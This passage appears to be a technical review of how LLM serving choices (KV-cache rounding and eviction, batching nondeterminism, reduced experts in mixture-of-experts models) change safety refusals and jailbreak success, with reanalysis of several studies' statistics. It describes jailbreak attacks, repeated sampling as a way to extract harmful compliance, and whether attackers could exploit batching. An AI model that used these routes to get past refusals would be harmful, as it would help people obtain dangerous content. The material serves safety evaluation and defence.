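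Kadadekar has deferred tests on models with 7 to 72 billion weights, on longer prompts and with other cache methods. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports avoiding E5M2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and testing E4M3 before using it with any Qwen model.

### Discarding cache entries

Rounding keeps every token in the cache at lower precision, while eviction keeps some tokens at full precision and discards the rest. Most eviction methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention.

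In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested one such method, FastKV, on Llama-3.1-8B. FastKV processes every token up to a chosen layer, then passes only a fraction of them, here 25%, to later layers. The attacks came from AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write persuasive jailbreaks. Eviction raised the average attack success rate over ten runs from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself wrote the attacks, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when a Mistral model wrote them.

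Ni and Lao suggest that the jailbreak's elaborate framing attracts most of the attention, so the method discards the words that make the request recognisably harmful, leaving too little evidence in later layers to trigger a refusal. But an earlier defence, RobustKV, discards the tokens with the least attention because a model can't answer a harmful request it can no longer access. Both effects seem possible, depending on which words remain.

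Their repair, AnchorKV, adds a second consideration to the ranking. They average a layer's keys over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

anchor = average key for harmful prompts − average key for harmless prompts.

This is the method other researchers used to find the refusal direction, applied to the cache. Each token gets a harm score that measures how far its key points along the anchor. The software turns the score into a penalty, with a strength λ that the operator chooses, and subtracts it from the token's attention ranking. At λ = 0, the method is identical to FastKV. On held-out prompts, the anchor ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time.

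AnchorKV thus removes more of the harmful words, even though Ni and Lao blame missing words for the original problem. It may work for the same reason as RobustKV, by removing so much of the request that the model can't fulfil it. Ni and Lao report a substantial gain in safety for a small loss of usefulness. They also find that too strong a penalty reverses the gain, as one would expect if a half-erased request is more dangerous than either a complete or a fully erased one. The right penalty strength may therefore differ between models and attacks.

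### Refusals without the usual phrases

Eviction can also change how a model words its refusals. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after a safety instruction and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. They compared the full cache with one that kept only the first four tokens and the last 30%, and scored the same replies in several ways.

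| Measure | Full cache | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by keyword rule | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals by HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals by a second model judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| School and college mathematics | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The keyword rule shows a clear loss of safety, but the two models that judged content show none. A person then labelled the 56 replies on which the keyword rule and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier in 53. Most were what Chen and colleagues call soft refusals, in which the model gives no harmful help but doesn't use a standard phrase such as "I cannot".

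The keyword rate fell by 20 points even without a safety instruction, so the loss of that instruction does not explain the change. Keeping the first 64 tokens instead of 4 raised the rate from 80.5% to 87.5%. The rate did not fall when there was no filler, and it held steady under SnapKV, a method that keeps the tokens that get the most attention from recent text. The largest gap was in Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights, where the keyword rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier found no harmful replies in either condition.

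A keyword-based audit would have wrongly reported a collapse in that Llama model. Xu and colleagues' results are less prone to this error because WildGuard evaluates the whole reply.

However, refusal rates measured by a classifier sometimes fall after eviction. When Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set, the rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, a drop that would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The keyword-based rate also fell by 4.5 points. On those prompts, discarding most of the cache probably made Qwen2.5-3B slightly easier to exploit.

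## Does a request get the same answer alone and in a batch?

Even with unrounded weights and an unrounded cache, a model can answer the same request differently depending on how many other requests the server processes with it, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order. Most of these numerical differences don't change the text, and most of those that do change only the wording. In tests of three small models, batching changed whether a reply was safe in about one or two cases per thousand.

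### How a batch changes a sum

The 16-bit format float16 has 11 significant binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can store only even numbers, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

- (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048. The first sum should be 2049, which float16 cannot store. It lies halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048. The same thing happens with the second 1.
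- 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050. The two small numbers first make 2, and float16 can store 2050.

Each number a layer produces is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. The GPU splits this sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. The fastest way to split it depends on the shape of the matrices, and a batch of 32 requests has more rows than a single request. The multiplication code, or kernel, may therefore split the sum differently for a larger batch. The same products are then added in a different order, which can change the last digits of the result.

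GPUs usually add at higher precision than in this example, so the changes are tiny, but they pass through the later layers and reach the logits. If the top two tokens are almost tied, greedy decoding may pick the other one, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from that token.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the most likely next token in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They ran passages of Wikipedia text alone and in a batch of 32, and the token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05. Nothing changed when they ran each passage alone a second time, which rules out ordinary variation between runs.

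The errors are also not random. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the kernel added numbers in the same order for all three.

The number format has a large effect. The next table again compares single passages with a batch of 32, using the same model on an Nvidia L4 GPU.

| Format | Smallest change in the gap between the top two logits | Changed tokens in 32,640 |
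|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 320 |

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many servers use, has three fewer significant bits than float16, so it rounds eight times as coarsely. About seven times as many tokens changed with bfloat16 as with float16.

The effect of batching also depends on the length of the text, in a way that is hard to predict. In bfloat16, batching altered more than half of the logit gaps for passages of 256 tokens and none for passages of 512. At 384 tokens, it altered none in a batch of 32 but more than half in a batch of 8. A test at one length and batch size could therefore find no changes even if users would get them at another.

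A low rate per token can add up over a whole reply. If each token had a 0.19% chance of changing, about a third of 200-token replies would contain at least one change. Banterhearts found a lower rate in its own batch tests, where 7% to 11% of replies differed from the replies to the same requests sent alone. Many of those replies were short, and a model usually predicts its own text with more confidence than a Wikipedia passage.

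### Three small models in batches of up to 32

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines several studies of whether these changes affect refusal. In the local study, Kadadekar ran Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in vLLM on a laptop GPU, with float16 weights and greedy decoding, and sent the same prompts alone and in groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about bias and common misconceptions. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science served as a control.

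Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the control labels. The two sets of prompts are not well matched, so this gap is weak evidence that safety is more fragile than other abilities. In a smaller repeat of the study, replies to safety prompts took roughly three to five times as long to generate as the control answers, presumably because they were longer. A longer reply has more points where two tokens are nearly tied and batching can change which one is chosen.

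The repeat used 187 prompts per model, chosen because they lay near the boundary between labels or had already changed. As one would expect, the rates were higher, at 1.68% for safety and 0.42% for the control. The changes were also concentrated in tasks that have little to do with an attack:

| Task | Labels changed by batching |
|---|---|
| Questions about common misconceptions | 3.1% |
| Questions about social bias | 2.6% |
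| Jailbreak prompts | 1.1% |
| General knowledge (control) | 0.8% |
| Plainly harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.0% |
| Science (control) | 0.0% |

Banterhearts describes the gap between safety and control at batch size 8 as statistically significant after correction for 20 comparisons. But the gap's *p* of 0.033 is too high, since the smallest of 20 *p*-values would have to be below 0.0025.

Sending requests at the same moment does not guarantee that the server puts them in one batch, so Kadadekar also sent lists of prompts in a single call, which does guarantee it. This changed 0.80% of safety labels, and the results agreed with those of the first method 99.4% of the time. The changed labels are good evidence that batching itself has an effect. The agreement adds little, because so few labels change under either method that the results would agree about 99% of the time even if the two sets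 of changes were unrelated.

### From 0.51% to 0.16%

A keyword rule produced these labels, and some of the changes it recorded were false. One cause was the apostrophe fault mentioned earlier. If a model refused with "I cannot" when the request ran alone and with "I can’t", spelled with a curly apostrophe, when it ran in a batch, the rule recorded a change from refusal to compliance. Banterhearts' fix removed 5 of the 49 recorded changes.

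All five came from one AdvBench prompt at different batch sizes, and they were the only changes recorded for AdvBench. After the fix, the local study therefore has no case where batching changed the label on a plainly harmful request.

The fix also weakens the claim that label changes tend towards compliance. Banterhearts reports that 13 of 17 label changes on harmful requests and jailbreaks went that way (*p* = 0.049), but that count still includes the five false changes. Without them it is 8 of 12, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

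Other false changes came from refusals in wording that the rule does not list, such as a reply that only calls the request dangerous and illegal. To find such cases, a reviewer read 63 candidate changes, compared the two replies in each, and judged whether the model had really switched between refusing and complying. This was true of only 17. Banterhearts Research Lab uses that share to correct the overall rate:

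0.6% × 17/63 ≈ 0.16%.

The 0.6% is a rounded figure from an earlier summary. Removing the false changes lowers the paper's actual figure of 0.51% to 0.14%, the same as the rate for the control questions. The local study therefore no longer shows that batching affects safety more than other abilities. The reviewer did not check the control labels, but errors are less likely there because each label depends on a single answer letter. Kadadekar's later test of 15 models also found nearly equal rates.

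One reviewer is enough to establish that most of the recorded changes were false, because two refusals in different words are usually easy to recognise. The exact share is less certain. If the 63 cases are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of real changes is 18% to 39%, or 0.11% to 0.23% of all safety labels. A second reviewer might also judge the borderline cases differently, and agreement between reviewers (kappa) can't be measured with only one.

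The review was also limited to pairs that the keyword rule had labelled differently. If a refusal in wording the rule didn't recognize turned into real compliance, the rule would have labelled both replies as compliant, and the reviewer would not have seen them. The 0.16% figure therefore corrects for false alarms but not for missed changes.

### Testing the cause directly

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the replies change because the order of addition varies, this kind of kernel should prevent those changes.

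Kadadekar selected 55 cases whose labels had changed in the local study and reran them on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Each case ran once with vLLM's standard kernels and once in its batch-invariant mode, with the same prompts, models and hardware.

| Mode | Cases | Label changed | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

If the mode made no difference, the chance of all 22 label changes falling on one side would be about one in two million. The text changes are even stronger evidence, because they do not depend on a keyword rule or a judge. The test shows that the cause is in the standard code, but it does not identify which part, because the mode also switches off several optimisations.

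The test does not show how common the problem is, because it included only cases whose labels had changed before. The 22 changes are 40% of those cases. Banterhearts Research Lab therefore treats the result as stronger evidence about the cause and leaves its estimate of how often the problem occurs at 0.16%.

The standard runs also show that a prompt that is unstable on one machine may be stable on another. Of the 55 cases, 30 gave the same text alone and in a batch on the H100, although their labels had changed on the laptop GPU. Of the 22 labels that did change on the H100, only 15 changed in the same direction as on the laptop.

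### The cost of batch-invariant kernels

Operators can't practically avoid the problem by processing requests one at a time, because that is much slower. In the local study's repeat, a batch of 32 raised Llama-3.2-1B's output from 1.8 to 47.5 replies per second.

Batch-invariant kernels keep much of that gain, but they can't always use the fastest way to split the work for each shape. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, they roughly halve speed. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* warns that its batch-invariant mode may reduce performance but gives no figure. It describes the mode as a beta feature, though an operator can turn it on with a single setting. With a fixed random seed, the mode is meant to make sampled replies repeatable as well.

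An earlier version of vLLM's mode needed an Nvidia H100 or newer. The current version runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware, and a separate version exists for Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers have tested the mode on models up to the size of DeepSeek-V3, including a few AWQ and FP8 builds.

An operator should still check the mode on the machine in use. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first vLLM version on their own GPUs and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant. They did not test the model the developers used, and the code has changed a lot since then.

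There are other ways to reduce or remove the variation:

- **Checking only the risky steps.** Since tokens change only when the top two logits are close, a server can use the fast kernels and recompute just those steps in a fixed order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that this means checking 8% to 18.6% of steps, depending on the model.
- **Running in float32.** They found no changed tokens in this format, but it needs about twice the memory and computation.
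- **Training for wider margins.** They also trained small models to separate the top two logits more clearly. On school mathematics problems, this cut the number of changed tokens by 35%, and the share of replies that differed in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training made near-ties rarer but did not make the remaining ones any safer, so it offers no guarantee.

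### Do other users' requests matter?

If the size of a batch can change an answer, the content of the other requests in the batch might change it too. An attacker could then flood a shared server with jailbreak prompts to weaken the model's refusals for other users.

The way a server computes a batch gives little reason to expect the content of one request to affect the answer to another. Each request has its own KV cache, and attention reads only that cache. Requests share the large matrix multiplications, but each has its own rows there, so one user's text is never used in computing another user's rows. Other requests can affect the order of addition only through the shape of the batch. A server that also rounded activations, with one scale for the whole batch, would be an exception, because one user's large values could set the step size for everyone. Putting several questions into a single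 prompt is also different, because the model reads them together and each can influence the answers to the others.

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) describes a direct test with the same three models. The lab sent each of 468 safety prompts alone and then with seven other requests of different kinds. The table shows how many labels changed, out of 1,404 pairs of replies in each row.

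| The seven other requests | Changed towards compliance | Changed towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 9 | 1 |
| Four harmless, three jailbreaks | 11 | 1 |
| Requests that models usually refuse | 8 | 3 |

"Compliance" and "refusal" are loose terms here because about half of the prompts concern bias or misconceptions, so the change may be from a less biased answer to a more biased one.

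Kadadekar reports no aggregate effect in this study, at a sensitivity of 4.7 percentage points, but notes that 28 of the 31 changes in the first three rows went towards compliance. With the fourth row included, the count is 36 of 42. The two findings differ because they come from different analyses of the same labels. The 4.7-point figure is calculated as if the two conditions had used separate prompts, and the paired tests on individual models had only two to six changed labels each. Pooling the models and comparing prompt by prompt gives a drop of about 0.6 points with jailbreaks in the batch, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1. So there was probably a very small effect.

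The content of the other requests in the batch made no visible difference. Across the 660 replies to harmful requests and jailbreaks, the models lost a net two refusals whether the rest of the batch was harmless or consisted of jailbreaks. In a separate test with two models, adding requests that models usually refuse gave no protection either, changing at most one label per model among 120 jailbreak prompts.

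Banterhearts suggests that most changes went towards compliance because many refusals are only slightly more likely than a compliant reply. A simpler explanation is that the models gave a safe reply to 74% of the prompts when each was sent alone. If every reply were equally likely to change, 74% of the changes would go towards compliance.

The evidence for a stronger tilt than that is weak, because the 31 changes are not independent. The published comparisons between conditions imply that they come from only 15 to 19 combinations of model and prompt, some of which changed in two or three conditions. Two of these combinations changed towards refusal, and given the 74% starting point, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% to 21% of the time. Banterhearts also added the test of direction after seeing the data, when it withdrew a first version of the report that omitted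 the pattern.

A more serious weakness is that Banterhearts Research Lab could not control which requests shared a batch. vLLM's scheduler decides that, and the lab confirmed the intended batch for only 2,466 of 11,151 observations, or 22.1%. If the rest ran alone, a true drop of 10 points would show up as 2.2. In that case, the study's sensitivity of 4.7 points means it could reliably detect only true effects above about 21 points. The narrower paired interval lowers that limit to about 5. The true share of shared batches was probably higher than 22.1%, because the models took noticeably longer to reply when other requests were present.

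### Batching compared with random sampling

Random sampling, which most public services use, changes far more replies than batching does. *The Instability of Safety* covers four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of several temperatures. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it samples tokens with the probabilities it assigns to them. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

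| Comparison | Prompts whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Alone and in a batch, three small models (keyword rule) | 0.51% |
| The same, after human review | about 0.16% |
| Five runs at temperature 0, by model | 4.9–12.0% |
| Five runs at temperature 1, by model | 12.6–23.6% |

An answer has more chances to change across five runs than across two, so the rows are not directly comparable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published stability scores imply that any two runs at temperature 1 would disagree on about 12% of prompts. That is more than 20 times the uncorrected rate for batching in Kadadekar's study.

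The results at temperature 0 are a reason not to apply the 0.16% to other models. With sampling off, two runs of Llama-3.1-8B would still disagree on about 2% to 3% of prompts. Some of this disagreement comes from the judge, which gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen2.5-7B produced identical text in all five runs. The text also varied, with Llama giving the same reply in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen for only 17.6%. The likely cause is GPU arithmetic in vLLM, which ran these models in batches of 32. The replies could be twice as long as in Kadadekar's study, and the third label made a change easier to record. Those differences may explain much of the gap from 0.16%, but larger models and longer replies could also be more sensitive to batching.

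Rounding the weights also has a larger effect than batching. Even the nearly harmless 8-bit builds in Kaya's study changed 3% to 10% of labels, although that test started each reply with a compliant opening. Heavy rounding also changes the overall safety score. In the repeat of the local study, going from Q8_0 to Q2_K cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 80% to 20%. Sending one, four or eight requests at once did not change either score, but that test ran in Ollama, which may have processed them one after another.

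### Could an attacker exploit batching?

An attacker has little control over the batch. Its size depends on other users' traffic and the scheduler, and even a lab with its own server could confirm in less than a quarter of cases that it got the batch it wanted. If 0.16% of prompts show a real change, an attacker would have to try about 600 different prompts, on average, to see one, and that change might be towards refusal.

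Repeating the same prompt would not help an attacker much either under greedy decoding, because a server uses only a limited number of orders of addition, which limits how many different replies a prompt can produce. With sampling, each reply is a fresh draw, so if a model complies with a request 5% of the time, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *The Instability of Safety*, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For half of those 454, the expected number of attempts before the first success was two or fewer. These figures slightly overstate how easily repetition works as an attack, because they include requests that the models often grant, such as those for copyrighted text. Repeating a request is still far more practical than trying to influence the batch.

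An attacker who had the weights could look for prompts that sit almost exactly on the boundary and hope that batching changes the answer. The result might not carry over to the target's GPU, as the H100 test showed. For a prompt that close to the boundary, a small change in wording would probably also change the answer, and the attacker controls the wording completely.

Batching causes more trouble for testers. An auditor who sends prompts one at a time may record a refusal that the live server does not give, or fail to reproduce a harmful reply a user reported. When comparing a quantized model with the original, researchers should run both at the same batch size or in batch-invariant mode. Otherwise, some labels will change because of batching rather than quantization.

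## Which models are fragile? Fifteen models and the limits of architecture as a guide

The local batching study covered three small models from two families, too few to show which kinds of model are most affected. Kadadekar's paper therefore extends the study to 15 models, and Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) describes the extension in full. Batching changed far more labels in some models than in others, but neither model family nor type of safety training reliably predicted which models would be most affected.

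This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of architecture, the design of the network, although the lab calls it a cross-architecture comparison. All 15 models are dense transformers, in which every token passes through all of a layer's weights. Models from different families also differ in their training data, safety training and reply length, any of which could explain a difference in the results. Some families even share a design, since DeepSeek's 1.5B model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Isolating the effect of architecture would require two designs trained on the same data in the same way, and the extension has no such pair.

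### Flip rates from zero to 2.39%

Each model answered 468 safety prompts and 485 capability prompts, alone and at the same five batch sizes as in the local study. Banterhearts Research Lab again used float16 weights, greedy decoding and a keyword rule. The flip rates below combine all five batch sizes, for 2,340 comparisons per model. The lab published individual text-change rates for only ten of the models.

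| Model | Type of safety training | Replies with any change in text | Safety labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT | 42.9% | 2.39% |
| SmolLM3-3B | DPO | – | 1.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | – | 1.24% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | SFT | 25.0% | 1.11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLHF | 9.4% | 0.98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RLHF | 13.9% | 0.68% |
| SmolLM2-360M | Distilled | – | 0.64% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHF | 6.1% | 0.47% |
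| OLMo-2-1B (DPO) | DPO | – | 0.47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RLHF | 9.9% | 0.43% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Distilled | 7.5% | 0.38% |
| StableLM-2-Zephyr | DPO | 13.3% | 0.38% |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | DPO | – | 0.34% |
| OLMo-2-1B (SFT) | SFT | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | SFT | 6.4% | 0.00% |

The models at the two ends of this ranking do differ. Phi-2's rate represents about 56 changed labels. One prompt can account for up to five of these, one at each batch size, so they must come from at least 12 prompts, compared with none in TinyLlama. The order in the middle is much less certain, because eight models lie between 0.34% and 0.68%, or 8 to 16 changed labels each.

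A model can have a low rate and still be unsafe. SmolLM2-1.7B refused at most 8% of any type of jailbreak prompt even when it ran alone, so it had few refusals to lose. TinyLlama's rate of zero may have the same cause.

As in the local study, most of the changes had little to do with attacks. In the first seven models the lab tested, questions about common misconceptions made up 11% of the safety prompts but accounted for 47 of the 104 changed safety labels. Plainly harmful requests accounted for 12 of the changed labels.

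Across the 15 models, batching changed 0.75% of safety labels and 0.80% of capability labels, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.94. The local study's uncorrected rates had suggested that safety was more fragile. In the extension, the ratio was 1.36 for the first seven models and 0.78 for the eight added later, so it depends heavily on which models the study includes.

The ratio also depends on how the study classifies the misconception questions. The technical report lists them as safety prompts, but the appendix to Kadadekar's paper lists them as capability controls. Counting them as capability controls would cut the ratio for the first seven models from 1.36 to about 0.58.

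Batching changed a similar number of safety labels in Qwen2.5-1.5B (23) and Phi-3.5-mini (26), but it changed only 2 capability labels in Qwen and 45 in Phi. Reply length may explain much of this difference. Qwen took almost five times as long to answer safety prompts as capability prompts, while Phi took longer to answer capability prompts. In six of the first seven models, the type of prompt that took longer to answer also had the higher flip rate.

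### More flips toward refusal

In the extension, 159 labels changed toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. Kadadekar presents this as the count for 15 models, but it includes three larger models with 7 to 15 billion weights that the lab tested separately. Without them, the count is 144 to 76. The net movement toward refusal is only about 0.2% of all comparisons.

This reverses the direction found earlier, even in the same models. For the three models from the local study, 36 labels changed toward refusal here and 7 toward compliance. In the earlier test that varied the other requests in a batch, 28 of 31 labels for these models had changed toward compliance. So the direction does not seem to be fixed for a given model. Differences in the GPU, the software or the scoring could explain the reversal.

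Banterhearts Research Lab tried to check whether changes lean toward refusal because of how often the models refuse. It assumed that 60% of changes would go toward refusal by chance, because the models comply with about 60% of the safety prompts. But by its own figures, about 65% of replies were safe. If every reply were equally likely to change, only about 35% of changes would go toward refusal, so the 71% it observed in the first seven models is more surprising than its test suggests.

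However, the lab calculated its *p*-value of one in a million as if every changed label were independent, although the same prompt may have changed at several batch sizes. Counting by model is safer. Six of the first seven models leaned toward refusal, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

### The mistake about alignment type

The lab grouped the models by the last stage of their training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for replies that people prefer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Distilled models learn from the output of a larger model. These labels are coarse because developers often combine several methods.

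In the first seven models, the type of training appeared to matter (*p* = 0.008). But the analysis treated all 16,380 comparisons as independent observations, an error called pseudoreplication. The 2,340 comparisons from each model are not independent, because they share the same weights and tendencies. Four of the models were in the RLHF group, and the other three groups had one model each. With only Phi-3.5-mini in the SFT group, the test could not separate an effect of SFT from a peculiarity of that model.

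The lab then added eight models, so that each group had three or four, and used one flip rate per model. The test statistic compares two kinds of variation:

*F* = (variation between the group averages) / (variation between models within a group).

The group averages were 0.64% for RLHF, 0.68% for DPO, 0.76% for distilled models and 0.92% for SFT. Models within a group differed much more than the averages did, and the SFT group contained both the highest and the lowest rate. The apparent effect had disappeared (*F* = 0.13, *p* = 0.942).

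This null result rules out the idea that all SFT models are fragile or that all RLHF models are stable, but the average difference between the two groups could still be fairly large. The published rates give a 95% interval of about −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points for the difference between SFT and RLHF, so SFT models could on average flip three times as often as RLHF models. A sample this small would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 points or more.

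Kadadekar also notes that the group averages fall well within an equivalence margin of 3 points. That adds nothing, because no model's rate exceeded 2.39%, so no two averages could have differed by 3 points. Banterhearts Research Lab's later synthesis describes the finding more accurately as ["absence of evidence, not evidence of absence"].

Comparisons within one family come closer to isolating a cause. The two OLMo-2-1B models differ in their later training, and 11 labels changed for the DPO version and 4 for the SFT version, a gap that chance could produce. In the Qwen2.5 family, the flip rate falls with size, from 0.98% at 1.5 billion weights to 0.68% at 3 billion, 0.47% at 7 billion and 0.30% at 14 billion. This suggests that larger models are more stable, and *MOMAT* likewise found that quantization changed a 13B model less than a 7B one. But there is only one Qwen2.5 model at each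 size, and the lab lost the raw files for the two largest when its session disconnected. Size is also a poor guide across families, since the two Phi models are among the larger of the 15 and among the most fragile.

### Can changes in wording identify fragile models?

The best predictor in the extension was output instability, the share of replies whose text changed at all under batching. Its correlation with the safety flip rate was 0.91 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). The correlation with the model's ordinary refusal rate was close to zero.

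Some of that correlation is built in, because a label cannot change unless the text does:

flip rate = (share of replies that change) × (share of changed replies whose label also changes).

The first factor varies about twentyfold in the table, from 2.1% to 42.9%. The second varied only from 2.9% to 10.4% in the first seven models. If the second factor were the same in every model, the correlation would be nearly perfect even though the screen detected nothing specific to safety.

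The keyword rule probably adds to the correlation. When a model rewords its replies more often, the rule is more likely to misclassify a reworded refusal as compliance. Human review removed most of these errors from the local study, but nobody reviewed the labels in the extension.

The correlation also depends heavily on the two Phi models. It is 0.93 across the ten models with published text-change rates, but without Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini it drops to about 0.50, which could be due to chance. Kadadekar left out one model at a time, but never both Phi models together, and found that the correlation stayed between 0.79 and 0.93.

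The lab suggests that a model whose text changes in more than 15% of replies is likely to have a flip rate above 1%. Of the ten models, only the two Phi models exceed that threshold. Below it, the screen can rank models wrongly: StableLM-2-Zephyr changed its text more often than Qwen2.5-1.5B (13.3% against 9.4%) but had fewer than half as many safety label changes.

The measurement is still useful because it needs no judge, and a model whose text never changes on a set of prompts has no flips on them. Banterhearts Research Lab acknowledges that nobody has validated the screen on outside data. An independent test would need new models, including several unstable ones from families other than Phi. It would measure text changes on harmless prompts and flips on separate harmful ones, with people checking the labels. Testers would have to fix the threshold in advance, and the screen would have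 to predict flips better than a simpler measure such as average reply length.

### Small errors in a mixture-of-experts model

Mixture-of-experts models differ more from the 15 models above than those models differ from each other. In each expert layer, a small network called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the *k* with the highest scores. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, uses 4 of 60. The layer then adds up the outputs of the chosen experts:

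output = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*),

where *f*₁ is the first chosen expert and *w*₁ is the weight that the router gives it.

This gives a tiny error a new way to grow. Suppose the fourth and fifth experts score 0.1001 and 0.1000. An error of 0.0002 can reverse their order, so the layer uses a different expert. The swap replaces the chosen expert with the lowest weight, which limits the damage, but the router makes such a choice for every token in every expert layer.

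In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) measured how stable such models are in ordinary use. They sent 472 harmful requests to each of seven models, with a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, then repeated the run with the prompts in a different order. The safety label changed for 1.7% to 7.6% of the prompts. Across the seven models, 69 replies became harmful and 64 became safe, so the total number of harmful replies rose by only five.

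These rates are mostly higher than those of the 15 dense models, but routing may not be the reason. The jailbreak put many replies near the boundary, the replies could be twice as long, and the models ran in the coarser bfloat16 format. The test included no dense model, so it can't show how much the router contributes. Mixtral's refusals under cache rounding don't isolate the router's effect either, because that error starts in the attention layers.

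### Running fewer experts

*SafeStart* mainly tested the common practice of using fewer experts per token to make these models faster. In vLLM this means changing one line of settings. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues kept about two thirds of the selected experts and compared each model with its original version on the same prompts. In the table, harmful compliance is the share of replies under the same jailbreak that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

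| Model | Router weights rescaled to a fixed total | Labels changed between two ordinary runs | Harmful compliance with fewer experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 4.2% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | No | 4.4% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 7.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 5.1% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 3.4% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 1.7% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 1.7% | −5.3 |

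General knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points in the three affected models, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. The rise in Qwen1.5-MoE is well established, because two human annotators also found a rise of 13.6 points. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they found that clearly harmful replies rose by only 2.5 points, which was not significant. The effect also depends on the attack, since Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change when the requests came without a jailbreak.

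The affected models differ from the others in how they weight the remaining experts when one is dropped. Suppose the router gives its four chosen experts weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, a total of 0.75. Dropping the last expert lowers the total to 0.65, so the experts contribute less to the layer's output. Some models avoid this by rescaling the remaining weights to keep the total the same.

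All five models that do not rescale, including two that the researchers added later, became significantly more compliant at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that do rescale, only Qwen3 became significantly more compliant, and only with 2 of its 8 experts, when its accuracy had collapsed. The researchers also lowered the experts' weights without removing any experts, and compliance rose in all three affected models. This experiment is much better evidence about architecture than a comparison of model families, because it changes one feature of a model and leaves its training alone. But compliance in Qwen1.5-MoE still rose when the researchers removed experts and restored the total weight, so lost weight isn't the whole explanation.

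The first columns of results also show that a model's instability under one serving change does not predict the harm from another. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the most unstable labels but the smallest rise of the three affected models. Ling-lite was less stable than Qwen1.5-MoE but hardly changed when it lost experts.

Most of the damage occurs at the start of the reply. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that became harmful already differed from the original at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore run all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that. On 889 new requests, this method reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 5.8–21.4 points to 0.6–2.6 points, depending on the model. It kept at least 85% of the gain in decoding speed at batch sizes of 8 and 32. The method can fail when the attack dictates the opening words. In Ling-lite,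 harmful compliance under such an attack rose by 12.5 points with the method and 6.8 points without it.

There is much less evidence on rounding the weights of these models. In the one direct comparison in *SafeStart*, the official 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE complied with the jailbreak 8.5 points less often than the original, although it lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts. One build is not enough to establish a pattern. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a workshop paper in which Szentmiklossy and colleagues (2026) found that compression made mixture-of-experts models less safe.

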